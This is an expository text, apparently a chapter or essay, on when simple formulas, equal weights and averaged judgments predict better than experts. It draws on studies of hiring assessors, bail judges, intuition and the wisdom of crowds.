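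On new cases, a regression with k cues fitted to n past cases explains less variance than the best formula, by about k/n of the variance that formula leaves unexplained. If equal weights correlate .95 with the best formula, they lose about a tenth of the variance it explains. By this rough calculation, regression needs more past cases to match equal weights when outcomes are harder to predict: about 10 per cue if the best formula has a validity of .70, about 30 if it is .50, and about 100 if it is .30.

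Published advice varies about as widely. Dawes put the minimum at 15 or 20 cases per cue. After testing the methods on real and artificial data, Dana and Dawes advised against regression unless errors are unusually small or there are more than 100 cases per cue (*The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, 2004, quoted in Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, 2018).

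Other simulations favour regression. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, found that equal weights did better only if the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. *Simpler Isn't Better*, which partly repeated Dana and Dawes's simulations with values meant to be realistic for social science, recommends keeping regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the variables are related. The results depend heavily on how unequal the simulated true weights are. If equal weights correlate only .61 with a best formula whose validity is .50, the rough calculation above suggests that regression predicts better after about five cases per cue.

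An analyst can compromise between equal weights and weights fitted entirely to the data. Newman got better results from ridge regression than from ordinary regression. Ridge regression shrinks the large, unstable weights that overlapping cues can produce. Laughlin proposed starting from equal weights and adjusting them based on the data, only slightly for a small sample and much more for a large one.

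### Random weights against hiring assessors

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) repeated the random-weight test on professionals doing their ordinary work. Doctoral-level psychologists at a consulting firm had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. They used interviews, tests and group exercises to rate each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was supervisors' ratings of job performance.

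Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven dimension ratings, drawing each weight at random between 0 and 0.5. In one version all candidates got the same random weights, and in the other each candidate got a new set. They ran each version 10,000 times.

| | Financial company (231 candidates) | Retailer, 1980–88 (195) | Retailer, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
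| New random weights for each candidate, average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Same random weights for everyone, average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Outcome-fitted model, same candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Runs in which the same random weights for everyone beat the assessors | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the retailer, every one of the 10,000 sets of random weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did. At the financial company, the random weights' average advantage was only .01. The assessors may have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings contained, from résumés for example, but they still did not predict better. The figures for the outcome-fitted model are too high for a fair comparison, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested it on the same people.

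Between 33 and 39 percent of the random sets also beat equal weights. (In the published averages, random weights did slightly better than equal weights at the retailer, which is hard to reconcile with those shares.) But nobody could have picked out the good sets without performance data, so Yu and Kuncel recommend simply adding up the scores when the best weights are unknown.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistency matters more than the choice of weights, noting that the assessors at the retailer did little better than random weights redrawn for every candidate. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by inconsistency, because redrawing the seven weights also changes their total, so a candidate who happens to draw large weights gets a high score almost regardless of the ratings. Redrawing the weights reduced validity by about half in their results. If they had first centred each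 dimension on zero, it would have reduced validity by at most about 13 percent, provided the dimensions were not negatively correlated on the whole.

Each company's inconsistency figure also pools between 23 and 30 assessors who saw different candidates, so it reflects disagreement between assessors as well as each assessor's own inconsistency. There were too few candidates per assessor to separate the two. Neither problem affects the main comparison, in which an arbitrary formula did as well as the professionals or much better.

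### When equal weights fail

Equal weights can be expected to work well under these conditions:

- Every cue helps to predict the criterion, and none matters many times more than the others.
- Every cue has the right sign, given the other cues in the formula.
- Higher values of a cue go with higher values of the criterion, at least roughly, whatever the other cues are. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship.
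- The cues are on a common scale. Adding a raw admissions test score of 750 to a grade average of 3.3 would leave the grades with almost no influence.
- No two cues have a strong negative correlation after their signs are set.

A weighted sum can work well even when the relationship between the cues and the outcome is not a straight line. In simulations with Len Rorer, Dawes found that weighted sums closely approximate many curved relationships, provided they are conditionally monotone, meaning that higher values of each cue predict higher values of the outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Errors in measuring the cues also bring the relationship closer to a straight line. For example, if success requires two abilities to each exceed a threshold, the ideal rule has a sharp corner, but noise in the test scores smooths it.

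The requirement about importance is easy to overlook. Suppose a doctor predicts the severity of a disease from a laboratory test and four mild symptoms, all uncorrelated and on one scale, and the best formula gives the test a weight of 10 and each symptom a weight of 1. The equal-weight model's correlation with the best formula is

(10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (√5 × √104) = .61

If the best formula has a validity of .60, equal weights achieve only .37, even though every sign is right. The test alone would achieve .59. A doctor's weights would help here even if they were far from exact, since a formula that gives the test a weight of 5 instead of 10 still correlates .98 with the best one. Rozeboom's advice to use a few round values, such as whole numbers up to 4, and ignore the second digit suits this case.

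The choice of weights also matters when cues are negatively correlated. Suppose a publisher ranks proofreaders by speed and accuracy, which correlate −.80 because people who read faster miss more errors. If the best formula counts accuracy double, equal weights correlate .71 with it, less than the .89 for accuracy alone. A manager who counted speed double instead would produce scores that had zero correlation with the best formula's. The two admissions officers also chose opposite weights, and their agreement depended on their cues not being negatively correlated.

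### What the expert contributes

An expert who can name a handful of useful cues and their directions often gains little by rating another hundred cases so that an analyst can estimate the weights. The choice of cues matters much more. On Goldberg's patients, equal weights on all 11 personality scores had a validity of .34, while Goldberg's own formula, with equal weights on only five, came within .02 of the best possible weighting. But an expert without recorded diagnoses might not have chosen the same five scores.

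Sometimes two well-chosen cues are enough to make a useful prediction. After a physician asked whether such a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along, Dawes proposed subtracting a couple's rate of arguing from their rate of lovemaking. In data from 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with ratings of happiness, although neither rate was a statistically significant predictor by itself. A study of 28 couples in Texas found a higher correlation, .81, perhaps because the participants rated their happiness after keeping count of both activities.

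Experts also turn what they observe into usable values. For instance, a cue that is best at some middle value violates the monotone condition until someone recodes it as the distance from that value. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors' coded descriptions of biopsies predicted survival in a regression, although their overall ratings of severity did not.

But experts can also get the coding wrong. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) connects Dawes's interest in simple methods with the case of a man on a secure psychiatric ward who believed he was growing breasts. The psychiatrists took this for a delusion and suspected that a parent's recent death had caused it. After six weeks somebody asked the man to take off his shirt, and it turned out that he was right and had a genetic condition. If a formula had used "delusional" as a cue, better weights would not have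 corrected the error.

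## What the judge knows and the model does not

The main objection to replacing a judge with a formula is that the judge may have information that the formula lacks. For example, one look at the man on the psychiatric ward settled a question that no weighting of the recorded cues could have.

The standard example comes from Meehl's 1954 book. A sociologist uses an equation based on facts such as age and academic specialty to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and gets a probability of .90. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would keep the .90 estimate. The equation does not account for broken legs because there were none in the several hundred cases used to build it.

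Few things that judges notice are as good a reason to override the model's prediction as a broken leg. A probability of .90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor goes out. A sign makes staying in the better bet only if it is more than nine times as common on the professor's nights at home as on nights out. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose the professor looks tired, and tiredness is three times as common on nights at home. The odds of going out fall only to 3 to 1, so a colleague who predicts a night at home whenever the professor looks tired will be wrong 75 percent of the time.

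The sign also has to be clear. Suppose that in 1,000 nights the professor has a broken leg once, and the colleague spots it but also wrongly suspects a broken leg on ten other nights. The professor stays in on about one of those ten nights, the usual rate. So the colleague overrides the equation 11 times and is right on about two of those nights.

Finally, the sign has to be rare. If it were common, it would appear in the records, and an analyst could add it to the formula.

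Judges sometimes have useful information that the model lacks. In the lens model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, C, the term for useful departures from the formula, averaged .03 when experimenters supplied the cue values and .13 when judges had to find them. Judges who gathered their own information apparently noticed things that the researchers had not recorded.

### The predicted judge

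Bail decisions provide a large test. An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and may notice things that are not in the court database. In a 2018 paper, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. This "predicted judge" is a model of the judge, although it imitates many judges at once and can use more complicated rules than a weighted sum.

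The researchers then simulated releasing the defendants whom the model rated most likely to be released, and this predicted judge did better than the actual judges. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that in this setting "the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information". The inconsistency might come from a judge's mood, or from something striking but irrelevant, such as a defendant's appearance. The result applies to the judges as a group, so some of them might still have used private information well.

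### Outcomes that nobody sees

Studies of bail have a problem called selective labels. Courts record whether released defendants miss a hearing or get arrested again, but a jailed defendant has little chance to do either. If a formula would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what would have happened. The missing cases are also not a random sample. If judges jail people who seem dangerous for reasons absent from the records, the released defendants will be safer than jailed ones with the same recorded cues, and a formula tested only on released defendants will look better than it is.

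Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Chance largely determines which judge gets a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. For each judge, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share of defendants released. They then extended the trend line to 100 percent, and estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were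 released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates.

If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant instead of extrapolating, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

### How many judges gain by overriding

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

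The 69 percent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the 90 percent figure is more robust. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

These judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, so they did not reserve overrides for rare exceptions.

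To find out what went wrong, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group and built a predicted judge for each. The two models performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This is partly because the researchers sorted the judges by results. Meehl had asked whether the best judge is merely the luckiest. That does not appear to be true of these judges, since their performance in the first half of their cases correlated .64 with their performance in the second half, after a correction for noise.

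The low-skill judges often reacted to the wrong things. They were less willing than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. After low-skill judges had heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants was also 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change.

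A court would have trouble picking out the skilled judges without outcome data. Years of experience, a law degree and the frequency of overrides did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Public scrutiny doesn't seem to help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers report that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

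Other professionals have overridden formulas more successfully. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers who screened calls with the help of a risk score. A software fault made the tool display wrong scores for some calls, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores. They could check the score against information they had about the call itself.

Economic forecasters routinely adjust their models' output. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared adjusted forecasts with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

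### Averaging the judge with the formula

Overriding a formula discards its answer, while averaging keeps both answers and doesn't require anyone to decide which cases are exceptions. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested combinations of managers' forecasts and simple statistical models in five business settings. In all five, the combination was more accurate than either alone. On average, it explained .09 more of the variance than the better of the two, a 16 percent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly .56 to .65. The study also examined weighting manager and model equally as a rule of thumb.

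Averaging does not always help. Suppose the model has a validity of m, the judge has a validity of j, and their forecasts correlate r. After putting both forecasts on a scale with a variance of 1, their sum has a covariance of m + j with the criterion and a variance of 2 + 2r. The validity of the average is therefore

(m + j) / √(2 + 2r)

Averaging the judge's and the model's standardized forecasts gives higher validity than the model alone only if j/m, the ratio of the judge's validity to the model's, is greater than √(2 + 2r) − 1, where r is the correlation between the two forecasts. If the forecasts are uncorrelated, the judge needs only 41 percent of the model's validity. This rises to 73 percent if they correlate .5 and about 90 percent if they correlate .8. A judge who mostly repeats what the model contains therefore has to be nearly as accurate as the model for averaging to help.

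Goldberg's typical psychologist had a validity of .28, or 61 percent of the .46 for the best weighting of the test scores. The lens model figures imply that the two sets of ratings correlated about .52, so the psychologist would have needed about 75 percent of the weighting's validity for an equal average of the two to beat the weighting alone. That average would have had a validity of only .42. Because C was positive, giving the psychologist a small weight could have helped slightly, but finding the right weight would have required outcome data.

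The judge's bias also matters. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averaging can improve sales forecasts even though experts tend to be biased. It treats an expert's forecast as the output of a model of the expert plus some unobserved intuition. Averaging with an unbiased model halves both the expert's bias and the contribution of the intuition, so whether it improves the forecast depends on the size of each.

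### The case for expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition seemed to work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a familiar pattern brings an answer to mind. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and enough practice with good feedback to learn them.

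Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues the nurses were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula built from the published literature would have left out the unpublished cues.

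Fire commanders also see the results of their decisions quickly, and there are probably early signs that a building is about to collapse. Stock traders may have no such signs, because a share's price should already reflect any public information that could predict how it will change. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. The predictions came true because the physician was spreading the disease.

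An earlier review by James Shanteau fits this account fairly well. Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, admissions officers, personnel selectors and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters likewise predict temperature and rain better than hail.

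Bail judges get particularly poor feedback. The judge who hears about a new arrest is generally not the one who released the defendant, and no judge learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. These missing outcomes make it harder for judges to learn, and they are a problem for researchers too.

However, meeting the two conditions does not establish that an expert will beat a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compare professionals with statistical rules. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still do worse than a linear model. A regular environment also helps formulas. The nurses had an advantage because they knew cues nobody had written down, and that advantage would shrink once someone recorded them. Researchers turned the cues into a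 training programme for new nurses.

It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political forecasting is impossible, and their main evidence is that experts consistently fail to beat newspaper readers at it. An expert's confidence doesn't settle the matter, because mistaken intuitions can feel just as convincing as skilled ones.

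### Choosing between them

Judges should normally follow the formula when it contains the important cues and has predicted recent cases well. They can still override it for exceptions that are rare, that a second person can verify and that would reverse the prediction. Averaging the judge's prediction with the formula's is a poor way to handle such exceptions. If the formula gives the professor a .90 chance of going to the cinema and a friend who knows about the broken leg puts it at 0, the average is .45, which is far too high.

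If the cases change, the formula keeps applying its old weights. The bail algorithm's developers updated it several times to reflect recent defendants, and the city stopped using it in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews.

Keeping the judge makes sense when the judge gets prompt feedback on many similar cases and relies on cues that nobody has managed to record. Ideally, the judge also has a record of beating the formula. A judge may notice that a case is unlike any before, which a fixed formula cannot do, but may also mistake it for a familiar one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Years of experience with other fires would not have taught them how such a building behaves.

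Averaging suits cases in which the judge and the model have similar validity and make different errors, as with managers who know their products and a model based on past sales. If a change makes only one of them wrong, averaging halves the resulting error, but it does not reduce an error that both make in the same direction. Equal weights are also no longer justified if one becomes much less accurate than the other.

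Whichever method an organisation chooses, it needs outcomes to find out whether the choice still works. It can record each override with the reason and check later whether the judge or the formula was right, but this fails when the override hides the outcome, as jailing a defendant does. If mistakes are minor enough, it can let the formula's decision stand in a random sample of the cases that judges wanted to override.

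## Averaging several judges

Averaging several judges, like averaging a judge with a formula, works best when they make different errors. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each estimate equals the truth plus a bias b that all the judges share, plus a random error. The random errors have mean zero and variance s², and any two judges' random errors have correlation r.

The error of the average is b plus the mean of the n random errors. To find the variance of that mean, we add the n variances of s² to the n(n − 1) covariances of rs² and divide by n². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

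b² + s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

which is the same as

b² + rs² + (1 − r)s² / n

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. The bias b is the same in every case, and rs² comes from errors that the judges share within a case but that vary between cases. The table shows the expected squared error for judges with a bias of 3 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = .3 | r = .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
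| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | 59 | 74 | 89 |
| 5 | 29 | 53 | 77 |
| 10 | 19 | 46 | 73 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 69 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 39 | 69 |

With r at .3, the random part of ten judges' average has a variance of .37s². An average of 2.7 independent judges (1/.37) would have the same variance. In general, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This approaches 1/r as n grows, so no number of judges whose errors correlate .3 is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

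Bias can be much larger than in the table. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which a large audience guessed how many Roman emperors there had been. The average guess was 19.5, and the answer was 134. Another 5,000 people from the same population would presumably have had about as low an average.

Someone who doesn't know the answer can't detect these errors by checking how well the judges agree, because the scatter among their estimates depends only on (1 − r)s². The estimates of the 100 judges in the last column would have a standard deviation of about 6.3. If we treated those judges as independent and unbiased, we would expect their average to be off by about 0.6, but it would typically be off by 8.3.

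### Majority votes

Judges often have to choose between two answers, such as whether or not a company will go bankrupt. If five independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the probability that most of them are right is

10 × .8³ × .2² + 5 × .8⁴ × .2 + .8⁵ = .94

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five judges are right. If all five make their mistakes on the same cases, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

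The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If an odd number of judges vote independently, and each is right with the same probability p, then the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as judges are added if p is above one half, and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

Correlated errors limit the majority's accuracy. Suppose 10 percent of cases contain something that misleads every judge, and on the rest each judge is independently right 89 percent of the time. Each judge is then right on 80 percent of all cases. A majority of five is right on 89 percent, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90 percent.

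Larger groups can even do worse. Suppose 70 percent of cases are easy and the rest are hard, and each judge has a 95 percent chance of getting an easy case right but only a 45 percent chance on a hard one. A single judge is again right on 80 percent of all cases, and a majority of five on 82 percent. But a very large group would get nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, for a total of 70 percent. Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be right more often than not on each kind of case, not just overall.

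### When an average beats the best judge

If the truth is 50 and two judges say 44 and 60, their errors are 6 and 10, but their average of 52 is off by only 2. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) say that two estimates bracket the truth when they lie on opposite sides of it. If the judges had said 54 and 60, their average would have been off by 7, which is the average of their errors of 4 and 10. The absolute error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the judges' average absolute error, and it is smaller whenever the judges bracket the truth.

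Many people expect the average of several forecasts to be only as accurate as the typical forecast. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about five committee members whose forecasts of attendance at a film series were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, respectively. Of the 96 adults, 67 expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30, which would be true only if the forecasts never fell on opposite sides of the actual attendance. If the members' errors were independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the average would be off by about 15, which is better than four of the five members but worse than the best one.

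An average can beat the best judge if the others are not much worse and their errors differ. With two unbiased judges whose errors are independent, the average beats the better judge as long as the standard deviation of the other judge's errors is less than 1.73 times that of the better judge's. The limit falls to 1.30 if their errors correlate at .5 and to 1.11 if they correlate at .8.

Adding a weaker judge can improve an average more than adding a stronger one. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 100. Averaging that judge's estimates with those of an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate .8 with the first judge's reduces the variance to 90. Averaging them instead with those of a less accurate colleague, whose errors have a variance of 150 but are independent, reduces it to 62.5. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that a group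 outperforms its members by the most when their judgments correlate as negatively as possible.

Davis-Stober and colleagues compare the group with one member picked by a lottery, which may favour the more skilled judges. They call the crowd wise if the expected squared error of its weighted average is no larger than that of the person picked. A plain average can fail this test if the lottery strongly favours the best judge. Weighting each judge by their chance of being picked always passes, because the square of an average error is never larger than the average of the squared errors. They conclude that combining judgments is almost always better than choosing one judge, unless the best judge can be identified with certainty.

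A crowd can be wise in this sense and still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a study of people predicting sports results and found that the participants were biased and their average was not particularly accurate, but that it still did better than the individuals.

The best judge on a particular question may also just be lucky, and few people stay ahead of the crowd over many questions. Simoiu and colleagues, in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, used 1,000 questions from 50 domains. The crowd's answer was better than about 65 percent of individuals on a single question, but better than about 85 percent over all the questions in a domain.

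### Averaging only the best few

Averaging only the judges with the best records is a compromise between trusting one judge and averaging everyone. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates by nearly 1,400 participants, and on about 28,000 economists' forecasts of six American economic indicators. They ranked the judges by their accuracy in either the previous round or all earlier rounds, then measured errors in the next round. The table gives each method's error as a proportion of the average judge's error. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

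| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | .63 | .79 |
| Best judge in the previous round | .88 | .85 |
| Best judge in all earlier rounds | .75 | .90 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the previous round | .66 | .74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | .58 | .76 |

Small crowds were clearly more accurate than the judge with the best record so far. Their advantage over the average of everyone was much smaller, and statistically clear only for economists chosen on their results in the previous round. The best size is also uncertain. Three economists chosen that way were enough to beat the whole panel, but it took six when they were chosen on all earlier rounds. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports better results from the top ten forecasters over five quarters than from the whole crowd. Mannes and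 colleagues, in a 2014 article covering 90 data sets, favour crowds of five.

Relying on the judge with the best record is risky because that accuracy may not last. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*. In the next half-year, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

In another of their experiments, 80 students decided which of 11 economists to rely on for 24 forecasts of an interest rate. Only 16 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. That average was off by .48 percentage points. Always using the top two economists from the previous period would have given an error of .51, the top three .47 and the top six .46, so the best of these rules would have reduced the error by only .02 points.

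Selecting judges is a crude way of weighting them by track record, and it requires known outcomes. Without those, averaging all the judges is safer.

### Why experts make the same errors

Averaging helped the economists less than it helped the laboratory participants. If the errors were roughly normal, squaring the ratios in the table gives the share of squared error that remained after averaging, which was about 62 percent for the economists and 40 percent for the participants.

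Experts tend to see the same data, and they often have similar training and methods. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the consequences by assuming that each expert takes a weighted average of the same cues and adds some noise. In this model, experts' judgments correlate more if there are more cues, if the experts use similar weights, and especially if the cues correlate with one another. They correlate less if the experts are noisy or put very unequal weights on the cues.

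When the cues correlated .50, the two admissions officers' scores correlated .93 despite their opposite weights, so the second officer would add little. If noise increases the variance of each officer's scores by a quarter, the correlation drops to .74, but averaging many such officers would only recover the scores they would have given without noise. Adding a judge with different information would be more useful. AI models trained on similar data can share errors for much the same reason.

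Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations between real experts' judgments. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, their forecasts had an average correlation of .60. Other studies found correlations of .76 to .79 in medicine, .82 to .96 in economic modelling and .84 to .97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu infer that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.

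But these are correlations between judgments, and accurate judges agree partly because they are all close to the truth. If c is the average correlation between the judgments and v is the judges' average validity, the validity of an average of n standardized judgments is

v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

Two judges with a validity of .90 and unrelated errors would correlate .81. As more such judges were added, the validity of their average would approach .90/√.81, which is 1, so averaging would eventually remove all the error. If judges with a validity of only .50 also correlated .81, the validity of their average could not exceed .56. Goldberg's psychologists resembled these weaker judges, as the small gain from averaging all 29 implies that their ratings correlated about .6.

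### Seeing other people's estimates

Judges can also acquire shared errors by influencing one another. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, giving five estimates for each and earning money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the last two.

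A few students gave enormous answers, so the ordinary average was often a poor estimate. For the murders, the average was 838 and the true number was 198. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean was still too low on all six questions, by between 12 and 55 percent.

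When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

The mean squared error of individual estimates equals the squared error of their average plus their variance, so if the variance falls and the group's error does not rise, the individual estimates have become more accurate on average. The harm comes when someone consults the group afterwards and mistakes its agreement for evidence that it is right.

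In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), groups of eight to ten students saw one another's estimates and confidence ratings, and exchanged reasons in an online chat for 90 seconds. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions. Students who answered again on their own did not improve on any. However, these comparisons measure individual accuracy, which can improve just because people move towards the middle of the group, so they do not show that discussion beats averaging the first estimates.

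### Discussion in separate groups

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, made that comparison in the experiment that included the question about Roman emperors. The 5,180 people in the audience first answered eight questions alone. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

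Averaging the answers of four discussion groups gave an error 49 percent smaller than averaging 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging 1,400 answers leaves hardly any individual noise, so the groups must have reduced the bias. On questions nobody had discussed, answering a second time improved the crowd's average by less than 3 percent.

The groups did not seem to be averaging in a cleverer way either. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident people, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those from all seven rules. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants said sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions. Other researchers have since replicated the main result in several settings.

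Navajas and colleagues found that the answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of five or ten people's first answers. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Averaging final answers from people in different groups produced an error 26 percent smaller than averaging the same number of final answers from fewer groups.

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963, also organises how judges influence one another. Each judge privately gives an estimate with reasons. A moderator passes these on without names, the judges revise their estimates, and the process repeats. The result is usually the mean or median of the final estimates. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a senior or forceful colleague. According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups usually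 outperformed both independent judges and ordinary discussion groups. They also cite a 1974 study in which groups given reasons as well as statistics were more accurate than groups given only statistics.

The exchange of reasons probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Lorenz and colleagues, whose students saw only numbers. Other people's numbers pull an estimate towards the group, which helps only if the truth lies in that direction. Mavrodiev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated this process and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. In Zurich, most estimates were too low and the average that students saw was usually too high, so it pulled many of them in the right direction. This may be why the group's error fell slightly when students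 saw the average.

A good argument can move everyone in the right direction, even if they all started too low. If someone points out that the Roman Empire lasted for centuries, a whole group may realise that an estimate of 20 emperors is too low. A persuasive bad argument can also mislead a whole group. Everyone would hear it in a single large discussion, but if the groups are separate, the others will not hear it and their answers can partly offset the mistake.

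Participants in these experiments answered factual questions that they could reason about together. Discussion is riskier when nobody in the group can tell a good argument from a bad one. If judges record their estimates before they talk, the original disagreement remains visible and an analyst can still average the independent answers.

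## Weighting and adjusting combined forecasts

A plain average gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one, and it tends to be too cautious when each judge knows only part of the evidence. To correct these problems, an analyst needs extra information, such as the judges' past accuracy or their guesses about what the other judges will say.

### Weights from test questions

In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their answers to test questions. Its users call it the classical model and have applied it to subjects including nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. The experts answer questions from their own field, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, judging that the true value has a 5 percent chance of being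 below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third.

If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values will lie below the lowest number, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges and 5 percent above the highest. The expert's "statistical accuracy" is the p-value from a test of this, roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, calculate the expert's weight by multiplying this p-value by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Many applications give no weight to experts below a cut-off.

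The accuracy score falls sharply as overconfidence increases. Suppose three experts each answer ten questions. The first expert has one true value beyond each end of the stated ranges and the other eight split evenly between the middle ranges, and scores .83. The second has two beyond each end and scores .10, and the third has three and scores .002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about eight times the weight of the second and more than 400 times that of the third.

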